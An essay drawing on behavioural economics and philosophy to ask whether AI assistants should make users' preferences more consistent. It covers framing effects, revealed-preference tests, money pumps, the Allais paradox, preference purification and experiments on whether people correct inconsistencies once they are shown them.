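# Should AI Assistants Make Their Users More Consistent?

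## What does it mean to make someone more consistent?

People's preferences, choices and professed values do not always fit together. Psychologists and economists have studied these inconsistencies for most of a century, and many have tried to reduce them. Such efforts are usually called debiasing, which means any intervention intended to bring a person's judgments or choices closer to a standard of accuracy or consistency. AI assistants can now attempt this with very many people at once. An assistant that keeps someone's calendar, drafts their messages and stores their past conversations can compare more of their choices than most friends or doctors can, and it can act on the comparison.

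Suppose a person tells her assistant that family comes first, then asks it to help her schedule weekend work for the third month running. The assistant could build the schedule, remind her of what she said, or leave her Sundays free without telling her. Which of these would help depends on why her request doesn't match her statement, and the assistant can't tell why from the request alone. She may have lost sight of something she cares about, or she may be working weekends to pay her daughter's school fees, which is a way of putting family first.

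### Preferences, values and judgments

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as Saturday at the office over Saturday at home, that someone states in words or shows in a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations and separates them from matters of fact. A judgment is an estimate of what is true or likely, such as that the busy period at work will end by June. If work is still busy after June, that judgment was wrong, but events can't prove a preference wrong in the same way.

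A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as family, honesty or achievement. Values help to explain preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because a bare ordering of two options doesn't include the reasons for it. In the paper's model of a decision, a person rates the options separately against each relevant value, tries to put the ratings on a common scale, and then acts. The second step sometimes fails, because some goods have no common scale.

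An inconsistency is a set of choices, preferences or stated values that cannot all fit one stable ranking or principle. This is a strict standard. Someone who says "family comes first" can work one weekend without being inconsistent, because the statement ranks values without settling what to do on a particular Saturday, and few people who say it mean that family wins every hour of the week. Working twelve weekends in a row is harder to reconcile with the statement, though nobody could say which weekend made it a contradiction.

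### Kinds of inconsistency

People often give different answers to the same question for no particular reason. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. The average person changed their choice on slightly more than 29% of the pairs, but the group's majority choice changed on only four. This random variation increases when trade-offs are hard. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) had people repeat choices between products and found that they contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one option was better on nearly every feature. The rate was more than four times as high when each advantage came with a disadvantage. For lotteries, it ranged from 16% to nearly 30%. People's estimates of the probability of a single event also shift without any new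 information, according to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). Choosing between an evening with the children and a deadline is one of the harder trade-offs in daily life, so an assistant can learn very little about a user from one unusual weekend.

Wording can also change people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that program A would save 200 people for certain, while program B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die for certain, while B had a one-third chance that no one would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain program, compared with 22% in the second.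 *The Online Laboratory* (2010) recounts these figures and reports a successful replication with online workers. Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least about half the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version. More recently, in *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the problem to 2,058 American adults twice, some weeks apart, with each person reading the same version both times. The difference between the two wordings appeared on both occasions.

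Some inconsistencies that seem to come from how a question is asked are partly random variation. Since 1971 psychologists have known that people often choose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that a stable preference needn't produce equal percentages in both formats. Someone who prefers the safe bet might choose it nine times in ten but price it higher only six times in ten, because pricing is the noisier task. Across two collections totalling 747 experiments, they found that 80 to 90% were compatible with stable preferences once they allowed for this. But that test is weak. When they linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assumed a particular shape for the noise, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groupings.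 Choosing made people more cautious in about half of these and pricing did so in the rest, so the instability is probably real, but the textbook view that choosing is what makes people more cautious looks doubtful.

Circular preferences break transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Transitivity is one of the choice axioms, the rules that decision theory expects a consistent chooser to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other colours seem equal. In the same way, the buyer prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each comparison is sensible, but together they leave the buyer with no best box.

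A gap between stated values and actions is harder to identify, because someone first has to decide what the value demands. In the weekend case, the gap could have any of three causes, and her calendar would look the same under each. One is weakness of will, meaning that she acts against her own better judgment each time her manager asks. Another is inattention, since each request concerns one weekend and nobody adds them up. The third is that she holds the value less strongly than she says.

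The same calendar could reflect a conflict between two sincere values. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used theory of basic values, holds that people everywhere feel a pull between self-transcendence, which includes care for those close to them, and self-enhancement, which includes achievement. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that even when a person can rank her options on each value separately, no rule for combining those rankings meets four plausible conditions and also yields a complete, transitive overall ranking. Their result applies only to rankings, and a person who can say *how much* more one weekend matters than another has more information for combining them, if she can put both values on one scale.

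Preferences can conflict across time as well. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. The standard economic model of patience rules this out. In that model, a good worth *v* now is worth *v*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> if it arrives in *t* days. Each extra day of delay divides the value by 1 + *r*, so the ranking of the two offers can't flip as they draw nearer. But people's rankings often do flip, and someone can sincerely plan in January to keep her March weekends free, then give up each one when it arrives.

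### What only looks like inconsistency

Undecided comparisons are the easiest to mistake for inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reflection will settle some of these in only one way, that others could go several ways, and that some have no resolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair of options a preferential gap when a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. Their example is a choice between a free country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Someone who faces such a gap can pick differently on different days without reversing a ranking, because she never had one. Indifference can also make choices look inconsistent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports a puzzling number of circular choices among three lotteries, and suggests that some participants were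 indifferent among all three but had to pick one.

Other choices rightly depend on context. Erna, a dinner guest in the encyclopedia's entry, declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. A visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both break a formal rule that an option nobody picks shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. Neither person is confused, because the orange makes it polite to take the apple, and the visitor learns something about the friend from the offer of cocaine.

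People also change their minds. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities has good reason to drop her fluoride toothpaste, and tastes shift even when beliefs don't. An assistant with a long memory is especially prone to mistake these changes for inconsistency, since it can compare a choice in September with a remark from March. A change of mind tends to last, so one rough way to distinguish it from the January-and-March pattern is to check whether the person returns to her earlier preference, as someone does when she keeps planning free weekends and then giving them up.

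### How economists score consistency

Economists test for consistency with choices alone. Suppose someone makes two shopping trips, and prices change in between.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 8 |
| Trip 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 |

On the first trip, the shopper spent 10 on the first basket when she could have bought the second for 8. This reveals a strict preference for the first basket, because with the 2 left over she could have added fruit or bread to the second. On the second trip, her choice revealed the opposite preference. No stable ranking in which more food is better can produce both choices.

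The general version of this test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. On trip *i*, the shopper faces prices *p<sup>i</sup>* and buys basket *x<sup>i</sup>*. Basket *x<sup>i</sup>* is directly revealed preferred to *x<sup>j</sup>* if she could have afforded *x<sup>j</sup>* when she bought *x<sup>i</sup>* (*p<sup>i</sup>*·*x<sup>j</sup>* ≤ *p<sup>i</sup>*·*x<sup>i</sup>*), and the preference is strict if *x<sup>j</sup>* was cheaper at those prices. Choices violate GARP if a chain of these preferences leads from one basket to another that was directly and strictly preferred to the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function, a numerical score that rises with every extra good, could have generated them.

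A pass-or-fail result is crude, so Afriat also proposed an index of how far the choices are from passing. It is the most common measure of its kind, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). We multiply each budget by a factor *e*, between 0 and 1, and count *x<sup>j</sup>* as affordable only if *p<sup>i</sup>*·*x<sup>j</sup>* ≤ *e*(*p<sup>i</sup>*·*x<sup>i</sup>*). The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions vanish. For the two trips, the shrunken budget of 10*e* exceeds 8 when *e* is above 0.8, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8 the budget equals 8, neither preference is strict, and the contradiction vanishes, so the shopper's index is 0.8.

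The safer reading of her score of 0.8 is that some utility function exists on which she always preferred her basket to anything more than 20% cheaper. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) argues against the common reading, that she wasted 20% of her money. That reading happens to fit her two trips, since buying each basket at the other trip's prices would have cost 16 in total and she spent 20. But Echenique gives another pair of trips that also scores 0.8, and there the same swap saves 35%. The index also doesn't reliably rank people. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who alternates between two sets. Both score 0.8, although Alice is plainly steadier.

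People's consistency scores are mostly high. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to divide tokens between two risky accounts, and compared their choices with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were 0.941 for the risk task and 0.946 for the shopping. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so people who shopped more consistently were no more likely to be consistent about risk. Scores for different laboratory tasks were correlated, at between 0.25 and 0.41, which suggests that consistency is several related skills rather than a single trait. An assistant can therefore infer little from someone's erratic grocery orders about how consistently she manages her savings.

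The score also depends on how the tasks are presented. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, recruited 347 Americans as a comparison group for a language model. They averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 on the standard version of the tasks. Their scores for risk and for choices over time fell when the instructions stated how many points one unit of a good required instead of how many units one point would buy.

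The test has a larger gap in the weekend case because it compares a person's choices only with her other choices, not with what she says she cares about. Someone who takes every weekend shift, whatever the pay, can score a perfect 1 while saying that family comes first. A person whose choices fit her stated values better can also score lower. An assistant could therefore raise someone's score by making her choices more uniform without bringing them closer to her values.

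### What an assistant can do

Whether any of these inconsistencies is an error is a separate dispute, and so is what an assistant should do about them. The available responses run from the least to the most intrusive:

1. Leave it alone. The assistant schedules the weekend work and doesn't mention family.
2. Ask. It inquires how she wants to handle weekends this month, or whether anything has changed, without suggesting that something is wrong.
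3. Flag neutrally. It tells her that she put family first in an earlier conversation and that this is the third month of weekend work. It doesn't hint at which side should give way, and she is free to keep both.
4. Recommend a repair. It advises her to turn down the Sunday shifts, or to stop describing family as her first priority.
5. Correct silently. It offers only schedules with Sundays free, or drafts a refusal to her manager as if that were the obvious reply.

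Each step down the list requires the assistant to know more. It can ask a question based only on a suspicion. To flag an inconsistency, it needs accurate records of what she said and did. To make a recommendation, it needs a view about which side is mistaken, which the calendar can't supply. Silent correction requires that same view and also removes the easiest way to find out that the view was wrong, because a person who never learns of the change has no reason to mention the school fees.

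## Is it an error to be inconsistent?

Economists who treat inconsistency as an error usually begin with what it can cost. Their best-known argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. It applies to circular preferences, and these are easy to fall into. The philosopher Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes a renter who is comparing three flats like these:

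| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Large | Long | Medium |
| Flat B | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |

The renter prefers whichever flat has more advantages. A beats B on size and nature, B beats C on size and commute, and C beats A on commute and nature. Suppose she has taken A, and the estate agent charges €10 for each swap. She pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A. She now has the flat she started with and is €30 poorer, although she preferred every swap to staying put. She is worse off by her own standards, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion about commutes or nature.

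A renter who sees all three offers coming loses much less, at least if the agent gives up once she refuses. Working backwards, she sees that if she held B, she would pay to move to A, so accepting B would leave her back in A, having paid three fees. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C, having paid €10 for a flat she likes better than her first one. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a series of offers that leads even someone who plans ahead to a sure loss, but it requires a very persistent trader. Sure losses also happen without such a trader. Someone who books a cottage every January for a weekend in March, then cancels every March to work, loses a deposit each year without ever staying there.

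The money pump gives the renter a reason to break the circle, but neither the pump nor the circle shows which choice came from faulty thinking. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) points out that anyone who wants to correct circular choices on another person's behalf must know which one did.

### Savage changes his answer

The most famous case of someone correcting his own inconsistency took place in Paris in May 1952. Leonard Savage had come to a conference to present what became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between two pairs of gambles. Savage later set them out as draws from 100 lottery tickets:

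| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, as many people do. These choices conflict with expected utility theory. In that theory, a person gives each prize a number *u* for how much she values it, multiplies each *u* by the probability of winning that prize, and picks the gamble with the highest sum. If we set *u* of nothing at zero, the first choice implies that *u*(500,000) is greater than 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*(500,000). Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000). The second choice implies the reverse, so no values for the two prizes satisfy both.

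Savage came to think he had made a mistake. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he reasoned that they shouldn't affect his choice. Without those tickets, both pairs come down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

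Allais thought the first answers were reasonable. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 has given up a certain fortune. Drawing the same ticket after choosing Gamble 4 is less painful, because she never expected to win. If that difference matters to her, the other 89 tickets are relevant to her choice after all.

Even if we accept Savage's principle, he didn't have to apply it the way he did. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, observe that Savage settled the conflict by inventing a third choice, between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and trusting his feelings about it more than his feelings about the other two. He could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which would have been just as consistent. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that a person can use Savage's reasoning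 to revise his own preferences, but that it doesn't justify outsiders in revising them for him. Experiments can test whether other people would follow Savage.

### When there is a right answer

The case for consistency is much stronger for judgments than for preferences, because we can check a judgment against the facts. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged, from personality-test scores, whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to match that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. These formulas used no information about the true diagnoses, yet they predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

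Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. Robyn Dawes tried it on a committee that admitted graduate students at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, while a formula imitating the committee reached 0.25. Clinicians and committees get tired or distracted and weigh similar cases differently on different days, while a formula weighs them the same way each time. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then found that the experts' weights were hardly needed. Formulas with random weights reached correlations of 0.30 for the patients and 0.39 for the students, as long as each weight had the right sign. Much of the benefit came from applying any sensible rule consistently.

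Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended this work in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. At one insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by 55%, when executives had expected about 10%. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose a surveyor's valuations of a house are £20,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £15,000. The typical error is then £25,000, since 20² + 15² = 25². Averaging many independent valuations would bring the error down towards £20,000, even if nobody knew they were too high.

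However, consistency alone doesn't reduce the error. If the surveyor repeated the first valuation every time, the valuations would all agree, but they would be as wrong, on average, as a single valuation was before. Similarly, an assistant that holds a user to whatever she said in March keeps one noisy answer and throws away the later ones. To reduce the error, it would have to combine her answers or find a better rule.

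Some choices have a right answer too. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell identical power under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest tariff, and we can safely call this a mistake because price ranks the options for any given amount of power. There is no similar measure for ranking a large flat against a short commute. If the renter picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, averaging her choices will reveal a preference only if she has one.

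### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that choices can't be inconsistent by themselves. Choices aren't statements, so we can't tell whether two of them conflict until we know what the person was trying to do. For example, a dinner guest might decline the last apple but take it if there were also an orange. The guest is following the same rule of politeness in both cases, which is not to take the last piece of fruit.

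Sen also showed that an option can matter because someone refuses it. A person who turns down food is fasting, but if the food were taken away, the same person would merely be going hungry. Removing the option to eat therefore changes what it means to eat nothing.

Defenders of the axioms reply that we have described the options badly. They say that taking the last piece of fruit is a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange, and that the guest's preferences over these options are stable. This preserves the axiom, but if any difference can make two options distinct, no pattern of choices can violate it. The renter could say that flat A offered against B is a different option from flat A offered against C, and her preferences would no longer be circular. John Broome, a philosopher who defends much of the standard theory, concluded that we must first decide which differences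 it is reasonable to care about. That is a value judgment, which we can't make from a record of someone's choices alone.

### Having no preference

The axioms also require completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People with gaps in their preferences, such as the chooser in the last section who couldn't rank freedom against security, break this rule. Slightly improving one option helps to tell a gap from indifference. If the renter is indifferent between A and B, taking €20 off the rent for A should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent before, and her values aren't precise enough to rank the two flats.

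Gaps in preferences also seem to allow a money pump. Suppose she holds A at the reduced rent. She has no preference between that and B, so she may as well swap. She has no preference between B and A at the full rent either, so she may as well swap back. She now has the same flat and pays €20 more, though neither swap went against her preferences.

She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up. She might trade freely between options she can't rank, but never accept one that is worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then give up the cheaper A for B, but must afterward refuse A at full price. Michael Mandler showed in 2005 that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves in this way, by keeping track of where they started. An observer who saw only her current options might call her inconsistent, since she would accept A at full price on one day and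 refuse it on another.

Critics find the rule odd because it makes her refuse a swap she would otherwise be free to make, even though A and B haven't changed. But she has a good reason to remember if the alternative is paying €20 for nothing. Infante and colleagues add that someone who never swaps anything is also safe from every money pump, although no ordinary ranking of options could describe their behaviour. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require complete preferences.

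### When both claims remain

Bernard Williams made a different objection to treating conflict as error in his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency*. Someone who decides that one of her two conflicting beliefs is false has no reason to go on holding it, but an obligation can remain even after she rightly decides to act against it. Williams discusses Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the expedition he commands. Even if he judged correctly which to do, the duty he failed to meet would still have been real, and he would have reason for regret.

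The same holds in less terrible cases. A mother who misses her child's concert to work may be right to do so and still owe the child an apology and another outing. If she decided that the concert had never mattered, she would be more consistent, but she would lose her reason to make amends.

Regret isn't proof of an unmet duty, since people also regret things they had no duty to prevent. For example, a driver who hits a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible. Williams's argument is also compatible with ranking one's options. A person can decide that work comes first this Saturday while accepting that both claims are real. But the argument does show that an assistant can't conclude that a value was a mistake just because the user chose against it.

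### The search for purified preferences

Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices are inconsistent and look for consistent preferences behind them. In this approach, called preference purification, they work out what a person would prefer if she made no errors of reasoning, and treat that as her true preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

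Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker worked out a more exact method in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory. The doctor first fits the answers with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, in which they give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. In this model, going from a 99% to a 100% chance can count for more than going from 10% to 11%, which would explain the usual answers to Allais. The doctor then removes the extra weight on losses and replaces the distorted weights with the true probabilities, but keeps the estimates of how much the patient values each state of health. The doctor uses this corrected model to choose the treatment.

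Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. Allais told people the probabilities, and anyone who had just read that the chance was 1% would have said so if asked. The model shows only that people choose *as if* they misjudged the odds, and it can't be used to distinguish a misjudgment from a sincere wish for certainty.

Their broader objection is that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine a Joe who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but is otherwise unchanged. This Joe knows exactly what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it. But if his values don't determine how to weigh health against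 pleasure, this knowledge won't either. He still feels drawn to whatever is displayed prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's errors may therefore leave him just as inconsistent.

They also describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Hardly anyone would defend that difference, but nobody can say which price was wrong.

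Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who had defended a cautious form of purification, replied that economists don't need to imagine an inner agent. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, separates three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. As a counterexample, he describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts alone show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were rational.

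*'On the Econ within'*, a rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds that Joe thinks small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their own resolutions. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for it, he might equally have regretted the fruit. Asking him which setting brings out his true self won't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. This reply works for Joe as described, but it is less convincing for someone who regrets the cake while eating it, since only her behaviour varies with the setting and her judgment stays the same.

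### Purification without an inner agent

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) offers the best later defence. It relies on structural rationality, the idea that being rational depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. For example, a person's attitudes don't fit together if they intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires eating fruit, and intend to eat cake instead. On Beck's account, Joe's purified preferences are those of the version of Joe whose attitudes do fit together but who is otherwise as similar to him as possible. That version needn't exist inside Joe, so the psychological objection no longer applies.

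But there may be two such versions. Joe could give up the cake or the intention to stay healthy, and each requires one change. Beck chooses between them using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. This may well give the right advice, but the advice no longer comes from Joe. The mother in the weekend case could likewise turn down the Sunday shifts or stop saying that family comes first, and consistency doesn't favour either.

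Another way to choose between a person's conflicting preferences is to look at what they have already committed to. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) gives special standing to choices that fit a plan based on a value the person feels strongly, endorses and keeps over time. If Joe has made such a plan, eating the cake is a lapse. This works for people who have settled a question and then weaken, but not for someone who has two conflicting commitments of this kind or who thinks today is a fair exception.

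Thoma grants almost all of the economists' case but still rejects purification. Even if the money pump and similar arguments show that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that they already have a particular set for economists to discover. Thoma calls this mistaken inference the precision fallacy. In one example, a renter considers a row of flats that differ only in their fittings, which change in tiny steps from plainly tacky to plainly tasteful. She sees no difference in taste between neighbouring flats, but she strictly prefers the last to the first. To be consistent, she must draw a line somewhere. Neither the theory nor her own taste determines where, so anyone who draws it for her has made a choice on her behalf.

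Outsiders who judge what a person really wants tend to favour particular answers. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging usually assume people really want the healthier option, and that Bleichrodt and colleagues' method pushes people towards neutrality about risk. Either might be a good policy, but economists can't defend it as simply giving people what they want.

### Leaving some comparisons open

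If purified preferences often don't exist, economists need another way to say what is good for someone by her own standards. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) defends an alternative that starts from a person's basic desires, such as those for health or a short commute, and treats her preferences as attempts to combine them. It builds on a two-step method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The first step sets aside choices a person made only because she clearly misunderstood the options. If Joe picks the more expensive energy tariff because he misread the price table, his choice doesn't count. The second step ranks one option above another only if he never chooses the lower-ranked one when both are available. If he sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, and understood the options each time, the method leaves the two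 unranked.

This deals well with vague desires, because it treats each of Joe's choices as a permissible way of balancing the things he cares about. But it gives less advice, because someone who wavers about most things will have few ranked options. Infante and colleagues say the rule is "rather unhelpful" until economists discard the suspect choices. The method could also miss real weakness of will, since a smoker who understands the risks perfectly and hates every cigarette hasn't misunderstood anything. Thoma adds that if we respect people's views about their own goals even when those views may be wrong, it isn't obvious why we should overrule their views about how to reach those goals.

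There is still no agreed method for inferring welfare from inconsistent choices. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, partly against the inner-agent objection. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists should state which values they rely on, because a definition of welfare fixed in advance can override a person's own view of their welfare.

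A doctor with an unconscious patient still has to rank the treatments, and an assistant booking a trip still has to pick a hotel. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional may resolve conflicts in a client's answers in order to act on them, provided the professional doesn't claim to have found the client's real preferences. This condition matters because a client can reasonably reject a working assumption, but a professional who claims to know the client's real preferences may dismiss the objection as another mistake.

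### Which inconsistencies are errors

The case for correction is strongest for judgments of fact and the choices that follow from them. If the mother schedules weekend work because she misread her contract and thinks the work is compulsory, an assistant can identify the error without taking a view about work or family. Random variation in her choices is harder to classify. Combining many choices can help recover a stable preference that some of them misrepresented, but it will produce a preference she never had if the variation comes from a gap in her preferences.

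Differences caused by wording are usually errors in a limited sense. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, both wordings describe the same outcomes, and someone who agrees that they do has no obvious reason to answer differently. If she does, one of her answers should probably change, but nothing in the problem determines which. It is also unclear which preference should change when preferences are circular, and circular preferences do harm only when the person keeps paying to switch. It is even less clear that the Allais choices are errors, because reasonable people reject the rule those choices break.

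People often have good reasons for menu-dependent choices, and gaps and moral conflicts aren't errors unless the person mishandles them. Whether a conflict over time is an error depends on what the person thinks at each stage. If she decides in January to keep her weekends free, then accepts a weekend shift in March while believing she should refuse it, she is failing by a standard she has held throughout. But if in March she sincerely thinks the work matters more, the January plan doesn't automatically bind her.

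In the weekend case, only the mother could tell the assistant which of these applies, and she may not have worked it out yet.

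## Do people want to remove their inconsistencies once they see them?

Savage decided that his answers to Allais contained an error once he saw which rule they broke. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether other people respond the same way. They collect choices that break an axiom, show people the conflict and let them choose again. Once a person understands an inconsistency, we can call it a mistake if they withdraw it and an intentional violation if they keep it. Under these definitions, the person who made the choices decides which it is, so nobody else has to reconstruct their preferences.

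The early experiments relied on argument. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make some choices, gave them arguments for and against several axioms, and then discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices obeyed the axioms either from the start or after the discussion. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) recounts that later researchers worried MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the conversation. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people only written arguments about the principle that Savage had used to correct himself, and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants rated the argument against the principle more convincing, even though most of them obeyed the principle in Allais's problem. Both of their 1974 experiments used imaginary money, and one had only 29 participants.

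### Agreeing to a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they wanted to follow a rule before anyone pointed out that they had broken it. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and tested six axioms, which are rules about choices between lotteries. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have it determine one of their choices or to make that choice themselves. Someone who adopted transitivity, and later chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A if the choice between A and C was selected for payment. Participants had to wait 30 seconds before answering. They didn't know which lotteries the rule would apply to, so they had reason to adopt only rules they would accept everywhere.

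Some people agree to whatever a researcher offers them. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C instead of A to anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

They then worked through 33 lottery problems, which the researchers had chosen because people often violate the axioms in them. Wanting to follow an axiom didn't help people follow it. People who had adopted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, and the difference could easily be chance.

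Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, with a neutral note explaining which choice would have followed the rule. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict standing 37% of the time. The few remaining responses were mixed, such as changing a choice in a way that still broke the rule.

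The results varied greatly from one axiom to another:

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B does so every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevance of extra options | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C picks A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
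| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | A lottery wins if it gives a better chance of reaching each prize level | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Independence is closely related to the principle behind Savage's correction, and people who broke it were more likely to leave the conflict in place than to correct it as he did. Nine in ten participants had adopted dominance, more than any other axiom, yet they corrected fewer than a third of their violations of it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the three axioms at the bottom of the table all involve mixtures of lotteries. They couldn't tell whether people disagreed with these axioms or just didn't see how they applied. Dominance also accounted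 for 194 of the 468 conflicts, so the overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which lottery problems the researchers included.

People may not have meant to keep the conflicts they left. Doing nothing took no effort, and participants faced about six conflicts on average. They left 31% of conflicts at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. The share of conflicts they left rose from 33% to 65%, which suggests that many of them were tired.

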